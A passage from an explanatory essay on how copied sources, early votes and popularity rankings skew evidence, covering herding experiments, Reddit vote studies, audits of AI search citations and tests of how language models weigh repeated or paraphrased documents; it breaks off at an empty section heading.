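The same arithmetic gives a general rule. A document that is right with probability p multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so a net lead of m such documents contributes m ln(p/(1 − p)). One opposing source that is right with probability q takes away ln(q/(1 − q)). Starting from even odds, the majority wins when

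m ln(p/(1 − p)) > ln(q/(1 − q))

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, each ordinary document has a weight of 0.85 and the better source has a weight of 2.20, so a lead of three ordinary documents is enough to outweigh the better source. The table gives the smallest lead that does so in other cases.

| How often an ordinary document is right | Lead needed against a 90% source | Against a 99% source | Against a 99.9% source |
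|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 70% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 | 5 |

This reasoning is sound for independent documents, and three ordinary investigations really should outweigh one that is right 90% of the time. But claims are easy to copy. If one ordinary investigation is copied twice and the 90% source disagrees with it, counting all three pages as independent gives the copied claim a 59% chance of being true, when the correct figure is 21%. Making the good source more reliable helps only slowly, because under this method of counting nine ordinary pages still outweigh a source that is wrong one time in a thousand.

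### How many sources are there really?

Most real documents fall somewhere between perfect copies and fully independent sources. For example, two writers may have read the same guide and then each tried vinegar on a few weeds. Statisticians describe this overlap with the correlation, r, between the sources' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

Suppose n sources each give an estimate with error variance σ², and the average correlation between pairs is r. The variance of their sum is nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ², so the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of k independent estimates has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of sources:

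n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, ten sources are worth 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.3. Adding more sources never raises the total above 1/r, about 3.3 here, so four independent sources would be better than any number of these.

Using this number to discount the odds, for example by treating seven overlapping yeses as if they were two, gives only an approximation, because the formula describes the accuracy of an average, and odds depend on how the copying happened. Suppose each of the seven yes writers had a 71% chance of repeating one shared investigation and otherwise did their own. Any two of them would both repeat it about half the time, so r is 0.5 and the effective number is 1.75. The approximation gives odds of 4.4 to 1 from the seven documents, while the exact calculation gives 6.1 to 1. After counting the three independent noes, the chance that yes is right is 26%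 by the approximation and 32% by the exact calculation, both much better estimates than the 97% from treating all ten documents as independent.

The shortcut fails badly when applied to all ten documents at once. If the seven yeses all repeat one investigation, 21 of the 45 pairs of documents are perfectly correlated, so the average correlation is 0.47 and the effective number of sources is 1.9. Shrinking the lead of four by the same ratio, 1.9 to 10, still leaves yes with a 66% chance, because the average doesn't reflect that all the copying was on one side. Applying the formula to each side separately gives one source for yes and three for no, which produces the correct 16%. A system therefore needs to know which documents share an origin, not just how much they overlap overall.

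## How votes and rankings magnify early opinions

Votes move a comment up the page, where more people read it and vote for it, so a claim can gain support without anyone writing a second document about it. To separate the effect of the comment itself from early luck, researchers would have to rerun the thread from the start. Nobody can do that with a real forum, but three researchers did it with a music website.

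### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their choices were independent of other people's. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of this group's downloads.

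The other visitors also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this group among eight parallel worlds, which were separate runs of the same process. All download counts began at zero, and people saw only the counts from their own world.

In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid, randomly ordered for each visitor, so a popular song was no easier to find than any other. In the second, visitors who saw the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

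In both experiments, a few songs took a larger share of the downloads in each of the eight worlds than in the baseline group. A song's share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the baseline group. Both effects were larger when the songs were ordered by popularity. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

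In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models and also reanalyzed the human data. For people, the earliest choices in a world predicted later downloads better than the songs' appeal in the baseline did only when the songs were ordered by popularity. So the counts alone influenced people somewhat, but chance early choices mattered more than appeal once the counts also determined which songs people saw first.

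A retriever has access to only one such world. A comment's high score in that world is some evidence of quality, but it doesn't show how the same comment would have scored if the votes in its first hour had been different.

### How people recover from false popularity

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran the market again with 12,207 people and showed some of them false download counts. After a start-up period, they inverted the chart by swapping the counts of the most and least downloaded songs, the second most and second least, and so on. They then let the counts grow without further interference. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

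In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed these data to see which way popularity was moving. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the inversion had put the less appealing song ahead, and in all 20 its lead shrank. The song that had been most popular before the inversion had to recover from the bottom of a list that people scrolled through. Even so, among the second half of visitors in one world, it drew 75 downloads against 74 for the song that had taken its place. In the other world, it drew 99 against 58.

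He then split the downloads in the original 2006 experiments into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the baseline ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The last column gives the correlation for a similarly sized sample of independent choices, which is roughly the highest correlation a world could be expected to reach.

| How visitors saw the songs | Earlier half | Later half | Independent choices, later half |
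|---|---|---|---|
| Counts shown, random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Counts shown, ordered by popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was close to complete in both experiments. That looks right for the songs listed in random order, but a noticeable gap remained at the end of the experiment that ordered them by popularity.

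A bad early lead lasts only if people respond to it strongly enough. Suppose 95% of people so far have picked the worse option. Its share holds up only if the next person is at least 95% likely to pick it too. If only 15% of people would pick it on their own, and seeing the count moves that figure halfway to the crowd's 95%, the next people pick it 55% of the time. That lowers its share, so the people after them pick it less often still, and the share keeps falling towards 15%.

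People in most of the experiments he reanalysed responded too weakly to others' choices for a lead to last. In one urn experiment of the kind used to study cascades, participants chose the wrong urn 77% of the time when they saw that about 90% of earlier guesses favoured it, and 57% of the time when 64% did. That fits the earlier laboratory finding that people tend to give others' choices too little weight.

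Most of these experiments stopped before popularity had settled, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 people. They made seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers or two proposals for helping the environment. In the main group, false counts gave the less popular option in each pair a starting share of about 93%. The first hundred people chose that option about half the time. In all seven cases, the other option eventually took the lead and kept it.

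Self-correction can undo accidents of timing, but it doesn't ensure that the top answer is true. "Better" here means whatever most people choose when they decide alone. If most gardeners would say on their own that vinegar works, because they saw the leaves wither within a day, self-correction will bring the thread back to that answer. Correction also takes time, so if a retriever indexes a thread on its first day, the early leader may still be on top.

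### What a single vote does

The music experiments took place on a site built for research, but Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect of early votes on a real, unnamed news discussion site. Over five months, they gave 4,049 of 101,281 new comments a single upvote and 1,942 a single downvote as soon as each appeared, and left the rest alone. Because they chose the comments at random, the groups were equally good on average.

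The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it too. After five months, those comments had final scores 25% higher on average than untouched ones. The mean score on the site was only 1.9, so 25% is about half a point. For retrieval, the number of high-scoring comments matters more than the average. *The Problem With Online Ratings*, Aral's account in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the early upvote made a comment 30% more likely to reach a score of 10. A system that collects only high-scoring comments would therefore pick up more of the ones that happened to get an early upvote.

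A downvote had no lasting effect. It led some readers to downvote too, but more readers upvoted the comment, apparently to correct a score they thought undeserved. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, suggested to MIT News that this could reflect a generally positive mood on that site. The herding also varied by subject, appearing for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, general news or "fun". It might or might not appear on a gardening forum.

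At least part of the effect of a fake upvote came from users changing their opinions, rather than from the vote attracting people who vote positively anyway. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) describes how the team followed the same users over time to check this. The fake votes brought in more voters, but the team found little sign that they brought in a different kind of voter. The same groups of users gave a larger share of upvotes when they saw a higher score.

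Sites can weaken this effect by hiding early scores. In 2013, Reddit let moderators hide comment scores for a set time after posting to reduce bandwagon voting. Votes cast in that window are more independent, although voters can still see the order of the comments and read the replies. A retriever that gets only the final total can't separate these votes from later ones.

### Do early signals still carry over?

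Reddit has changed a great deal since 2013, and bots now take part alongside people. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run there between April 2025 and January 2026. The researchers selected 2,442 recent posts and comments with few votes from 12 general-interest communities. They gave most of the users who had written them a symbolic award, which appears as a public badge below the post, from either an account that looked human or an openly labelled bot. A private message gave one of four reasons for the award: the user's logic, emotional tone or moral integrity, or a random lottery. The two types of account and four reasons made eight groups, and a ninth group received nothing.

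The awards did not make people post more in the next 12 hours. Authors who got a lottery award from a bot wrote fewer contributions, and less text in total, than the control group. When a seemingly human account praised an author's morals, the author's later contributions received more votes. Both findings are weak. The researchers had planned to correct for the number of comparisons they made but reported uncorrected figures, and none of the differences from the control group would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for eight kinds of award. The results also contradict an earlier Reddit experiment, which found that anonymous awards encouraged people to contribute, although that experiment took place before the site overhauled its award system.

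The experiment didn't test whether early approval still attracts more approval on Reddit. It used awards, which don't add to a score, and measured what the recipients did next, whereas Muchnik and colleagues had measured what happened to the comment that got the vote. Oda and colleagues recorded the score of each treated post every two hours for two days, but they report no results from them. They speculate that upvotes and likes may be losing their power as users grow more cynical. To find out, someone would have to repeat the 2013 experiment with real votes on Reddit today.

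### When people see only what is already popular

Most participants in these experiments could reach every option, but search users rarely go far down a list, so they may never see an unpopular page. Van de Rijt tested an extreme version of this on a separate group of about 550 people within his longer experiment. Each of them saw only the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same option, the computer recorded it as the new participant's choice. With the same false head start as before, the worse option now kept its lead permanently on two of the seven questions.

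A short calculation explains why. Let x be the share of earlier choices that went to the worse option, and let q be the chance that someone who sees both options picks it. The next recorded choice is the worse option with probability

x² + 2x(1 − x)q

The first term covers people who see only the worse option, and the second covers people who see both. Their sum is larger than x whenever q is above one half. On the two questions that locked in, 40% and 31% of people chose the worse option when they saw no counts. The counts raised this share to 54% and 55% among people who saw both options, which put q just above one half.

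Even when q is below one half, recovery is very slow. If x is 93% and q is 40%, only 13% of people see both options, and the next person chooses the worse option 91.7% of the time. If everyone saw both, that would happen 40% of the time. Limited exposure therefore preserves the worse option's early lead even if people who see both usually choose the better one.

### From rank to clicks and back

A search engine that learns from clicks creates a feedback loop. A page's rank determines how many people see it, only people who see it can click on it, and those clicks help determine its next rank.

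Suppose two pages answer the vinegar question, and the search engine ranks them by clicks. The page listed first is by an enthusiast, and the second is by someone who dug up the roots and found them alive. Out of every hundred searchers, 60 click the first result, and the other 40 compare the two and choose the page about roots. The enthusiast's page gets more clicks, so it stays first indefinitely.

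If only 40 in every 100 searchers automatically click the first result and the other 60 click the page about roots, that page gains 20 clicks on its rival per 100 searches, even from second place. But if the enthusiast's page began with a lead of 1,000 clicks, the page about roots needs 5,000 searches to catch up. That may take a day for a common question and years for a rare one.

Junghoo Cho and Sourashis Roy argued in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity* (2004) that the whole web was in a loop like this. They followed the pages of 154 websites for seven months and found that the most-linked fifth gained about 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none. Popular pages may have been better, so the researchers built a model to isolate the effect of search. In the model, people who browse by following links visit pages in proportion to their popularity. When everyone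 uses a search engine instead, visits rise with roughly the 9/4 power of popularity, so a page that is twice as popular gets nearly five times the visits. A good new page takes more than sixty times as long to become widely known in this case as it does when people browse by following links.

The model in effect assumes that everyone looks at the same ranked list. Santo Fortunato and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006). People type different queries, and each query brings up its own small set of pages. A page with few links can rank first for "do dandelion roots survive vinegar" because no heavily linked page answers that question.

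Researchers compared websites' traffic with the number of links pointing to them. If everyone relied on a single popularity ranking, a site with ten times as many links should get about 63 times the traffic. If people just followed links, it should get ten times as much. In the data it got only about six times as much, less than either account predicted. This is good evidence against the idea that search sends all web traffic to a few sites, at least for the web of 2006. It doesn't show that the best page gets the most traffic on any one question. The limit on popular sites' advantage also depends on varied queries, so a system that rewrote many differently worded questions into the same few searches would weaken it.

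Within a single list, ranking by popularity can help or hurt. Azadeh Nematzadeh and colleagues simulated this in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017), with users who chose sometimes by quality and sometimes by popularity rank. They varied how much effort it took to look further down the list. When looking took a lot of effort, users stuck to the first few items, and whatever got there early stayed there. When it took almost none, users choosing by rank spread their choices so widely that the ranking carried little information. Between these extremes, relying moderately on popularity brought better items to the top than ignoring it did. No one has a simple way to tell where a given forum or search page falls on this scale.

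Ranking by popularity can even favour a minority view. Fabrizio Germano, Vicenç Gómez and Gaël Le Mens called this the few-get-richer effect in *The few-get-richer* (2019). Suppose ten pages answer a yes-or-no question about vinegar, nine with yes and one with no. Half of all searchers click whatever is on top, 35% want a page that answers yes, and 15% want one that answers no. If the pages start in random order, the no page gets 20% of the clicks on average, because everyone who wants a no has to use it. Each yes page gets about 9%. The no page therefore tends to rise to the top, where it gets 65% of the clicks.

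Now suppose there are five pages on each side. The 15% who want a no divide their clicks among five pages, so a yes page rises to the top and the no pages together get just 15% of the clicks. The minority view loses most of its audience when more pages make its case. Germano and colleagues derived this effect mathematically and also found it in an online experiment with human participants. The effect is the same whether a dissenting page was written by a careful gardener or a crank, so reaching the top this way doesn't make the page more likely to be right.

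The outcome depends a good deal on how the ranking is designed. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) showed participants science stories under several ranking rules. When they ordered the stories by estimated quality instead of raw popularity, the better stories became popular more reliably, even though people could still see each other's ratings. Such an estimate has to account for how many people saw each item, since ten clicks from twenty viewers suggest a better page than a hundred clicks from a thousand. A page that nobody has seen can't be judged this way, so some researchers propose temporarily placing a few randomly chosen pages near the top.

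## Which sources AI search systems select

Audits published between October 2025 and November 2026 measured three kinds of popularity: how many votes a comment has, how many visitors a website gets, and how well known a brand is. Reddit Answers strongly favours comments that already have high scores, and general AI search engines mention famous brands more often than obscure ones. However, most of those engines cite less popular websites than ordinary Google search does.

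### The comments that Reddit Answers picks

Reddit Answers is useful for studying the influence of votes because every post and comment it can use has a score. Goyal and colleagues took posts from 20 communities where people ask for advice or support on subjects such as personal finance, law, parenting and health anxiety. They used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to turn each post into a short question. They then asked Reddit Answers 10,000 of these questions three times each, and collected the 30,000 answers and the full threads behind them, which contained 14.68 million comments.

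Comments in busy and quiet threads differ in many ways besides their scores, so the researchers compared each comment only with others in the same thread, which share a topic, an audience and an original question. They counted a comment as selected if Reddit Answers listed it as a source or quoted it. They then estimated how each feature changed the odds of selection when the other measured features stayed the same.

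A comment's score mattered most. A rise of one standard deviation in score rank within a thread, or about 29 percentile points if scores are evenly spread, multiplied the odds of selection by 2.88. That would raise a 5% chance of selection to 13%. The median selected comment was at the 91st percentile in its thread, compared with the 45th for the median unselected comment.

Early comments were also more likely to be selected, even over later ones with the same score rank. Selected comments appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Early comments also tend to collect more votes, so they seem to benefit from both their timing and their score.

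Unpopular comments were rarely selected. Only 0.53% of selected comments had a score of zero or below, compared with 5.1% of all comments. The odds of selection were about a quarter lower for comments that Reddit marks as controversial than for similar comments without the mark.

The system was also more likely to select formal comments and less likely to select comments that sounded like personal experience. Votes and position in the thread accounted for only about a third of the disadvantage for personal experience. So the comment from the gardener who writes "I dug mine up a month later and the roots were alive" could be passed over for its style as well as its low score.

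Even when an AI search system selects such a comment, its answer may not show what kind of evidence the comment was. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers built from them. Readers who don't follow the links may be unable to tell whether a gardener tested something herself or read the advice somewhere.

### What the retriever finds and misses

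Each question came from a real post, so Goyal and colleagues knew of at least one relevant thread for each and could check whether Reddit Answers found it. It found the thread for 35.7% of questions from large communities (median 3.5 million subscribers) and 42.6% of questions from smaller ones.

Posts with higher scores were easier to find. In large communities, a post with ten times the score had about 64% higher odds of retrieval, enough to raise a typical post's chance from 36% to 48%. Posts with many close substitutes were harder to find. For example, if a post was one of fifty similar threads about vinegar, the search might retrieve another of them instead.

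A system that misses the original thread may still find another that answers the question just as well. The researchers tested this on 589 questions, using software to score how closely each thread's meaning matched the question. For 79% of the questions, no retrieved thread came closer than the original. They conclude that better matches don't explain why the system draws on so many communities, about seven per answer. But the questions were summaries of the original posts, so those posts were almost bound to match best. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the retrieved threads were less useful.

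The researchers ran the whole set of questions three times, about five hours apart. For large communities, two runs of the same question used exactly the same source threads 42% of the time, and in nearly 90% of those cases the two answers were almost identical in wording. When the sources differed, only one of 8,657 pairs of answers was almost identical. Smaller communities showed the same pattern, although their sources changed more often.

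Nearly all the variation between runs comes from retrieval, so a thread missing from one answer might turn up on the next run. A single answer is therefore weak evidence about what the system leaves out.

### Do high scores just mark good comments?

People often upvote comments because they are useful, so a system that ignored votes and looked only for useful comments could still select many high-scoring ones. Goyal and colleagues could not change a comment's score and observe the effect, so they cannot say whether Reddit Answers uses scores at all.

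The researchers checked two ways in which relevance might explain their results. One is that many low-scoring comments are replies to other comments, and might just say "thanks" or "same here". But among comments that replied directly to the post, a one-standard-deviation rise in score rank still multiplied the odds of selection by 2.86, almost the same as before.

The researchers also estimated how much influence unmeasured qualities would need, compared with the measured ones, to explain a result away. For the disadvantage of personal experience, they would need about six times as much. The researchers report no such figure for score, so the main finding depends on the first check, which removes replies that were never meant to answer the question but doesn't separate good direct answers from bad ones.

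The researchers also didn't measure whether the answers were wrong. Many of the questions, such as what has helped most with people's health anxiety, have no single correct answer. The researchers used two automated checkers to see whether the underlying comments supported 2,000 claims in the answers. The checkers often disagreed, but both found no support for 8.7% of the claims. This check doesn't test whether the comments are true, so a claim that vinegar kills dandelions permanently would pass easily because many comments say it does.

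The audit is therefore strong evidence that these answers overrepresent high-scoring and early comments, but it doesn't show that the answers would be more accurate without this skew.

### Famous brands, with and without search

Researchers can run a different kind of test with brand names, changing the name on a page and leaving everything else the same. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) measured how often AI search engines mention well-known brands, then ran this kind of test.

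The researchers put 80 shopping questions in Italian, such as which motorbike insurance to choose, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. They asked each question in four versions, once on its own and once after each of three short descriptions of a buyer. They ran each version ten times with web search on and ten times with it off, which gave 19,200 answers across the three models. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google.

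With search on, the most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the engine. Turning search on did not reduce this advantage. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off and 0.89 more with it on.

Search can find pages about lesser-known brands that the model has never seen, but this may help those brands less when the model doesn't search or starts by searching for a famous brand. Gemini searched in only 44% of the cases where it could. GPT-5.5 sometimes named a famous brand in its first query, before it had read any results. Of the travel brands it went on to mention, 45% of the most popular were already in its first query, compared with 7% of the least popular. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%.

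A query that contains a brand's name tends to return pages about that brand, so the model's built-in knowledge can determine which evidence it finds, and the answer will still look well sourced. For 95.5% of GPT-5.5's brand mentions, at least one retrieved page contained the brand's name.

This part of the study can't show that popular brands got more attention than they deserved. They may sell better products or serve more of the people who ask. The researchers didn't measure quality or compare the engines with ordinary search. They also included only brands that at least one engine had mentioned five or more times, which leaves out the most obscure ones. Adding a description of the buyer weakened the link with popularity somewhat, perhaps because a specific request gives an engine more than fame to base its choice on.

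### The same product under another name

In the experiment, Monaco and colleagues gave models a shopping question and five real product pages, and asked for a ranking. They changed only the names on one page. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and the three earlier models on 24 questions, all without web search.

With its real brand and product names, the page had an average rank of 3.21 in a list of five. With invented names, it fell 0.44 places to 3.65. Most of the drop came from changing the brand name and the rest from changing the product name. Rewriting the page in styles that marketers recommend, without changing any facts, moved it by only about 0.02 places.

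Among real brands, being better known made little difference. The page ranked 0.05 places higher under a better-known rival's name than under a lesser-known rival's, a gap that could easily be chance. But it ranked 0.19 places higher under the lesser-known rival's name than under an invented one. The models seem to have penalised unfamiliar names instead of rewarding brands in proportion to their fame.

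This makes the results of the first part of the study harder to explain by brand names alone. If a more famous name does not improve a page's rank, popular brands may appear more often mainly because models recall them first or because search returns more pages about them. Search was off in the experiment, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Preferring a recognised name is not clearly a mistake. A careful buyer might also avoid an unknown insurer, even if its website lists the same terms as a rival's.

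### Position and memory

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) traced AI search from query to citation. For 90 days in the summer of 2026, they collected answers to 651 questions about home internet in the United States and 55 about specialised business software. They used GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Perplexity's Sonar, which are smaller than the leading models. They later asked the questions again, this time recording which pages the GPT model retrieved and in what order.

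On average, the GPT model retrieved 26 pages per question about home internet and cited three of them. It cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first, but 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Every page it cited came from its own search results.

Pages at the top may get more citations because they are better, or because the model tends to cite whatever comes first. To separate the two, the researchers took eight sources for each of 100 questions and rotated their order. The GPT model cited the same source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last. The Gemini model cited it 57% to 59% of the time in every position. The GPT model therefore gives highly ranked pages an unearned advantage, which worsens any popularity bias in the ranking. The Gemini result suggests that this position effect isn't inevitable.

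Links may be one source of such a bias. Among pages on the same website, those linked to by more outside sites got more citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of linking sites was associated with 34% more citations from Gemini, but only 4% more from ChatGPT. But Chen and Koudas counted the links after the citations, so some pages may have gained links because AI answers had cited them.

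The GPT model's memory affected its search queries, its citations and the brands it mentioned. It put a brand into its queries 67% of the time if it would have recommended that brand without searching, compared with 11% for other brands. At equal rank, websites it would have recommended from memory had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. In 46% of cases where it mentioned a brand that the user hadn't named, no page it cited named that brand. Monaco and colleagues found far fewer unsupported brands, partly because they checked brands against every page the search returned, not just those the answer cited.

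Chen and Koudas also ran their own experiment, in which they wrote equally long factual descriptions of competing products and asked models to pick the best three, with names hidden or revealed. Revealing a name could hurt a product's chances as well as help them. In the GPT model's answers, Spectrum, a large American cable company, was 33 percentage points less likely to make the top three when its name appeared, while Google Fiber was 12 points more likely. Spectrum may have done worse because many of the questions were about fibre internet.

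In another version, the prompt included a statement that the names had been assigned at random and carried no information. The same description still reached the GPT model's top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. What a model has learned about a company could be useful evidence when the name is real, but it affected the GPT model's rankings even when the names were random.

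The GPT model's memory had less influence in the market for specialised software, where it included few of the companies. The model added a brand to 3% of its queries in that market, compared with 28% for home internet. When the model cited an independent page that named a company, the odds that its answer also named the company were about 40 times higher, compared with four times higher for home internet. A good source may therefore have more influence on an obscure subject than on one where the model already tends to favour certain names.

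### Less popular websites than Google's

In one study, however, AI search systems were less likely than ordinary Google search to select popular websites. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared ordinary Google results with five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. It measured popularity with Tranco, a public ranking of the million most popular websites. About 89% of the sites in Google's ordinary results were on the list, compared with 81% to 86% for the AI systems. On average, 27% of the sites that Google's AI Overviews used were not among the first hundred ordinary results for the same query.

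GPT-4o, when free to decide whether to search, was a partial exception. It had the smallest share of sites on the list, but the listed sites it used were more popular than those in Google's results, with a median rank of 1,124 compared with 2,352. It usually didn't search, and averaged only one link for every four answers.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using queries collected in December 2025. The table shows how often sources came from the 1,000 most popular websites, for 7,439 queries where all three systems returned sources.

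| | Google results | AI Overviews | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First source only | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

Google results and AI Overviews differ little across all sources but a lot in the first source, which readers are most likely to notice.

Gemini used popular websites less than ordinary search did partly because some of them tell Google not to use their pages in Gemini's answers. These sites include the *New York Times*, the BBC, Reuters, Facebook and Yelp, none of which Gemini cited. AI Overviews may still use their pages. Even after the researchers accounted for blocking, both AI systems were less likely than ordinary search to use popular sites.

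Less popular sites are not necessarily better. For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues checked news credibility ratings, which were available for about half of the sources. Ratings were medium or low for 15.0% of the rated sources in Gemini, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 10.6% in ordinary search.

A popular site can also host an unreliable source. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua took place, an AI Overview included the false claim that Paul had won. Of the several pages it cited, the only one that made that claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

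Both comparisons used models that were old by December 2026. More recently, Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages their GPT model retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. About half of those pages came from websites that did appear in the results. AI search therefore still finds different pages from Google, but this doesn't show whether they come from less popular sites.

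### How much Reddit reaches other AI systems

If general AI search engines rarely used Reddit, herding in its votes would affect them less. Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of their questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. When required to search, GPT-4o-mini gave 2,105 citations, none to Reddit. GPT-5 gave 2,065, seven of them to Reddit. Both relied much more on institutions such as the US tax service, Britain's National Health Service and the Mayo Clinic, even though all the questions came from Reddit.

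Results differ for other systems and subjects. Reddit made up 13% of Gemini's citations in Chen and Koudas' questions about home internet. The GPT model they tested often retrieved Reddit threads but seldom cited them. A thread's odds of being cited were 0.3 times those of other pages at the same rank. Citation counts may therefore understate Reddit's influence, because a model can use a thread's content without citing it. None of these audits measured how often that happens.

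ChatGPT's use of Reddit also seems to have dropped abruptly in August 2026. *Reddit's ChatGPT citation share fell 86 percent* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that Reddit's average share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% between 18 July and 7 August to 0.52% between 14 and 17 August, based on data from Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI citations. Promptwatch warned that a data-collection problem could be partly responsible, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). But Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) found a similar fall of 88.9% in separate data, so the drop was probably real. The decline was smaller in Google's AI Overviews (11%) and its more conversational AI Mode (31%).

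The cause of the drop in Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations is unknown. On 8 August, ChatGPT began running many more searches limited to particular websites, but Reddit's share fell most sharply six days later. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) looked for a change in the hidden instructions that OpenAI gives ChatGPT and found none. An earlier drop had an unrelated cause, according to Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained*.

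ChatGPT still uses Reddit for some searches. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a case in which it searched a single Reddit community, looked back over ten years of posts, and took six of its eight citations from there. One community's votes may therefore still matter a great deal for some questions. Any average figure for Reddit's share can also be out of date within a week.

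### Popular sites, popular comments and popular names

These findings can all be true because they concern different choices. Reddit Answers searches only one website, so the popularity of websites hardly matters, and the remaining differences are between communities, threads and comments. A general search engine chooses among millions of websites, and most of their pages have no votes. An answer can include a brand from the model's memory, regardless of which websites the engine cites.

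A general AI search engine can cite unpopular websites and still repeat popular advice. If someone asks how to get rid of dandelions, it might cite three small gardening blogs that Google ranks far down its results. All three bloggers may have taken their advice to use vinegar from the same highly upvoted Reddit thread. The engine might also add the best-known brand of weedkiller from the model's training data.

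Herding depends more on how popular a claim is than on how popular the website is, and none of these audits measured the popularity of claims. They counted votes, visits and searches for brand names, but didn't record how many sources made the same claim or where those sources got it. A shift towards smaller websites could bring in gardeners who have dug up the roots, or just more people repeating the tip.

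## How models weigh repeated, majority and first-placed documents

When seven of ten documents say that vinegar kills dandelions permanently, how much their agreement should count depends on where they came from. Audits of finished answers can't show whether a model takes this into account, so researchers copy, reword or move a document in the model's context, or add one that disagrees, and check whether the answer changes.

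### One document reworded, or several different ones

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built GroupQA, a set of 1,635 yes-or-no questions, for this purpose. GPT-4o wrote the questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and they cover 95 subjects. For each, Naphade searched Google for the claim and for its opposite, and kept the most relevant paragraph from each page. That produced 15,058 documents, about nine per question, split almost evenly between yes and no.

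Four models answered each question without documents and then with them. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the documents reversed the model's answer. In one test, the model read everything Naphade had collected on the question. In two others, it read only documents that opposed its first answer, up to ten of them. These were either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single one. The flip threshold is the smallest number of documents that reversed an answer, averaged over the questions with a reversal.

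| Model | Flip rate, all documents | Flip rate, distinct opposing documents | Flip rate, paraphrases of one opposing document | Flip threshold, distinct / paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 17.1% | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 / 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 21.5% | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 / 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 / 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 / 1.95 |

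All four models changed their answers more often when given paraphrases of one document than when given distinct documents. A reader who recognised the paraphrases would count them all as one document, so the models did worse than if they had naively given each paraphrase the same weight as a distinct document.

The flip thresholds seem to contradict this, since paraphrases needed more documents on average to change an answer. Llama-3.1-70B's results show how both can be true. Distinct evidence changed more answers with one or two documents, and paraphrases overtook it only as more documents were added. The extra reversals therefore came late and raised the average number of documents needed. Repetition can't explain the difference at one document, so rewording may have made the text a little less persuasive.

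Repetition had less effect when the context already contained a disagreement. When Naphade gave the models one document on each side and then added more to one side, they changed their answers less often than before and needed more documents to do so. Extra paraphrases soon stopped making much difference to Llama-3.1-70B, while distinct documents kept more of their influence. In the smaller models, paraphrases were sometimes still more effective than distinct documents.

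When Naphade asked, the models recognised about 90% of the time that their documents conflicted, so failing to notice the disagreement wasn't the main problem. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) similarly reports that in 16 language models, a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity, before it wrote anything, that its documents contradicted each other. The models still gave confident answers.

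### Reasons to doubt the GroupQA result

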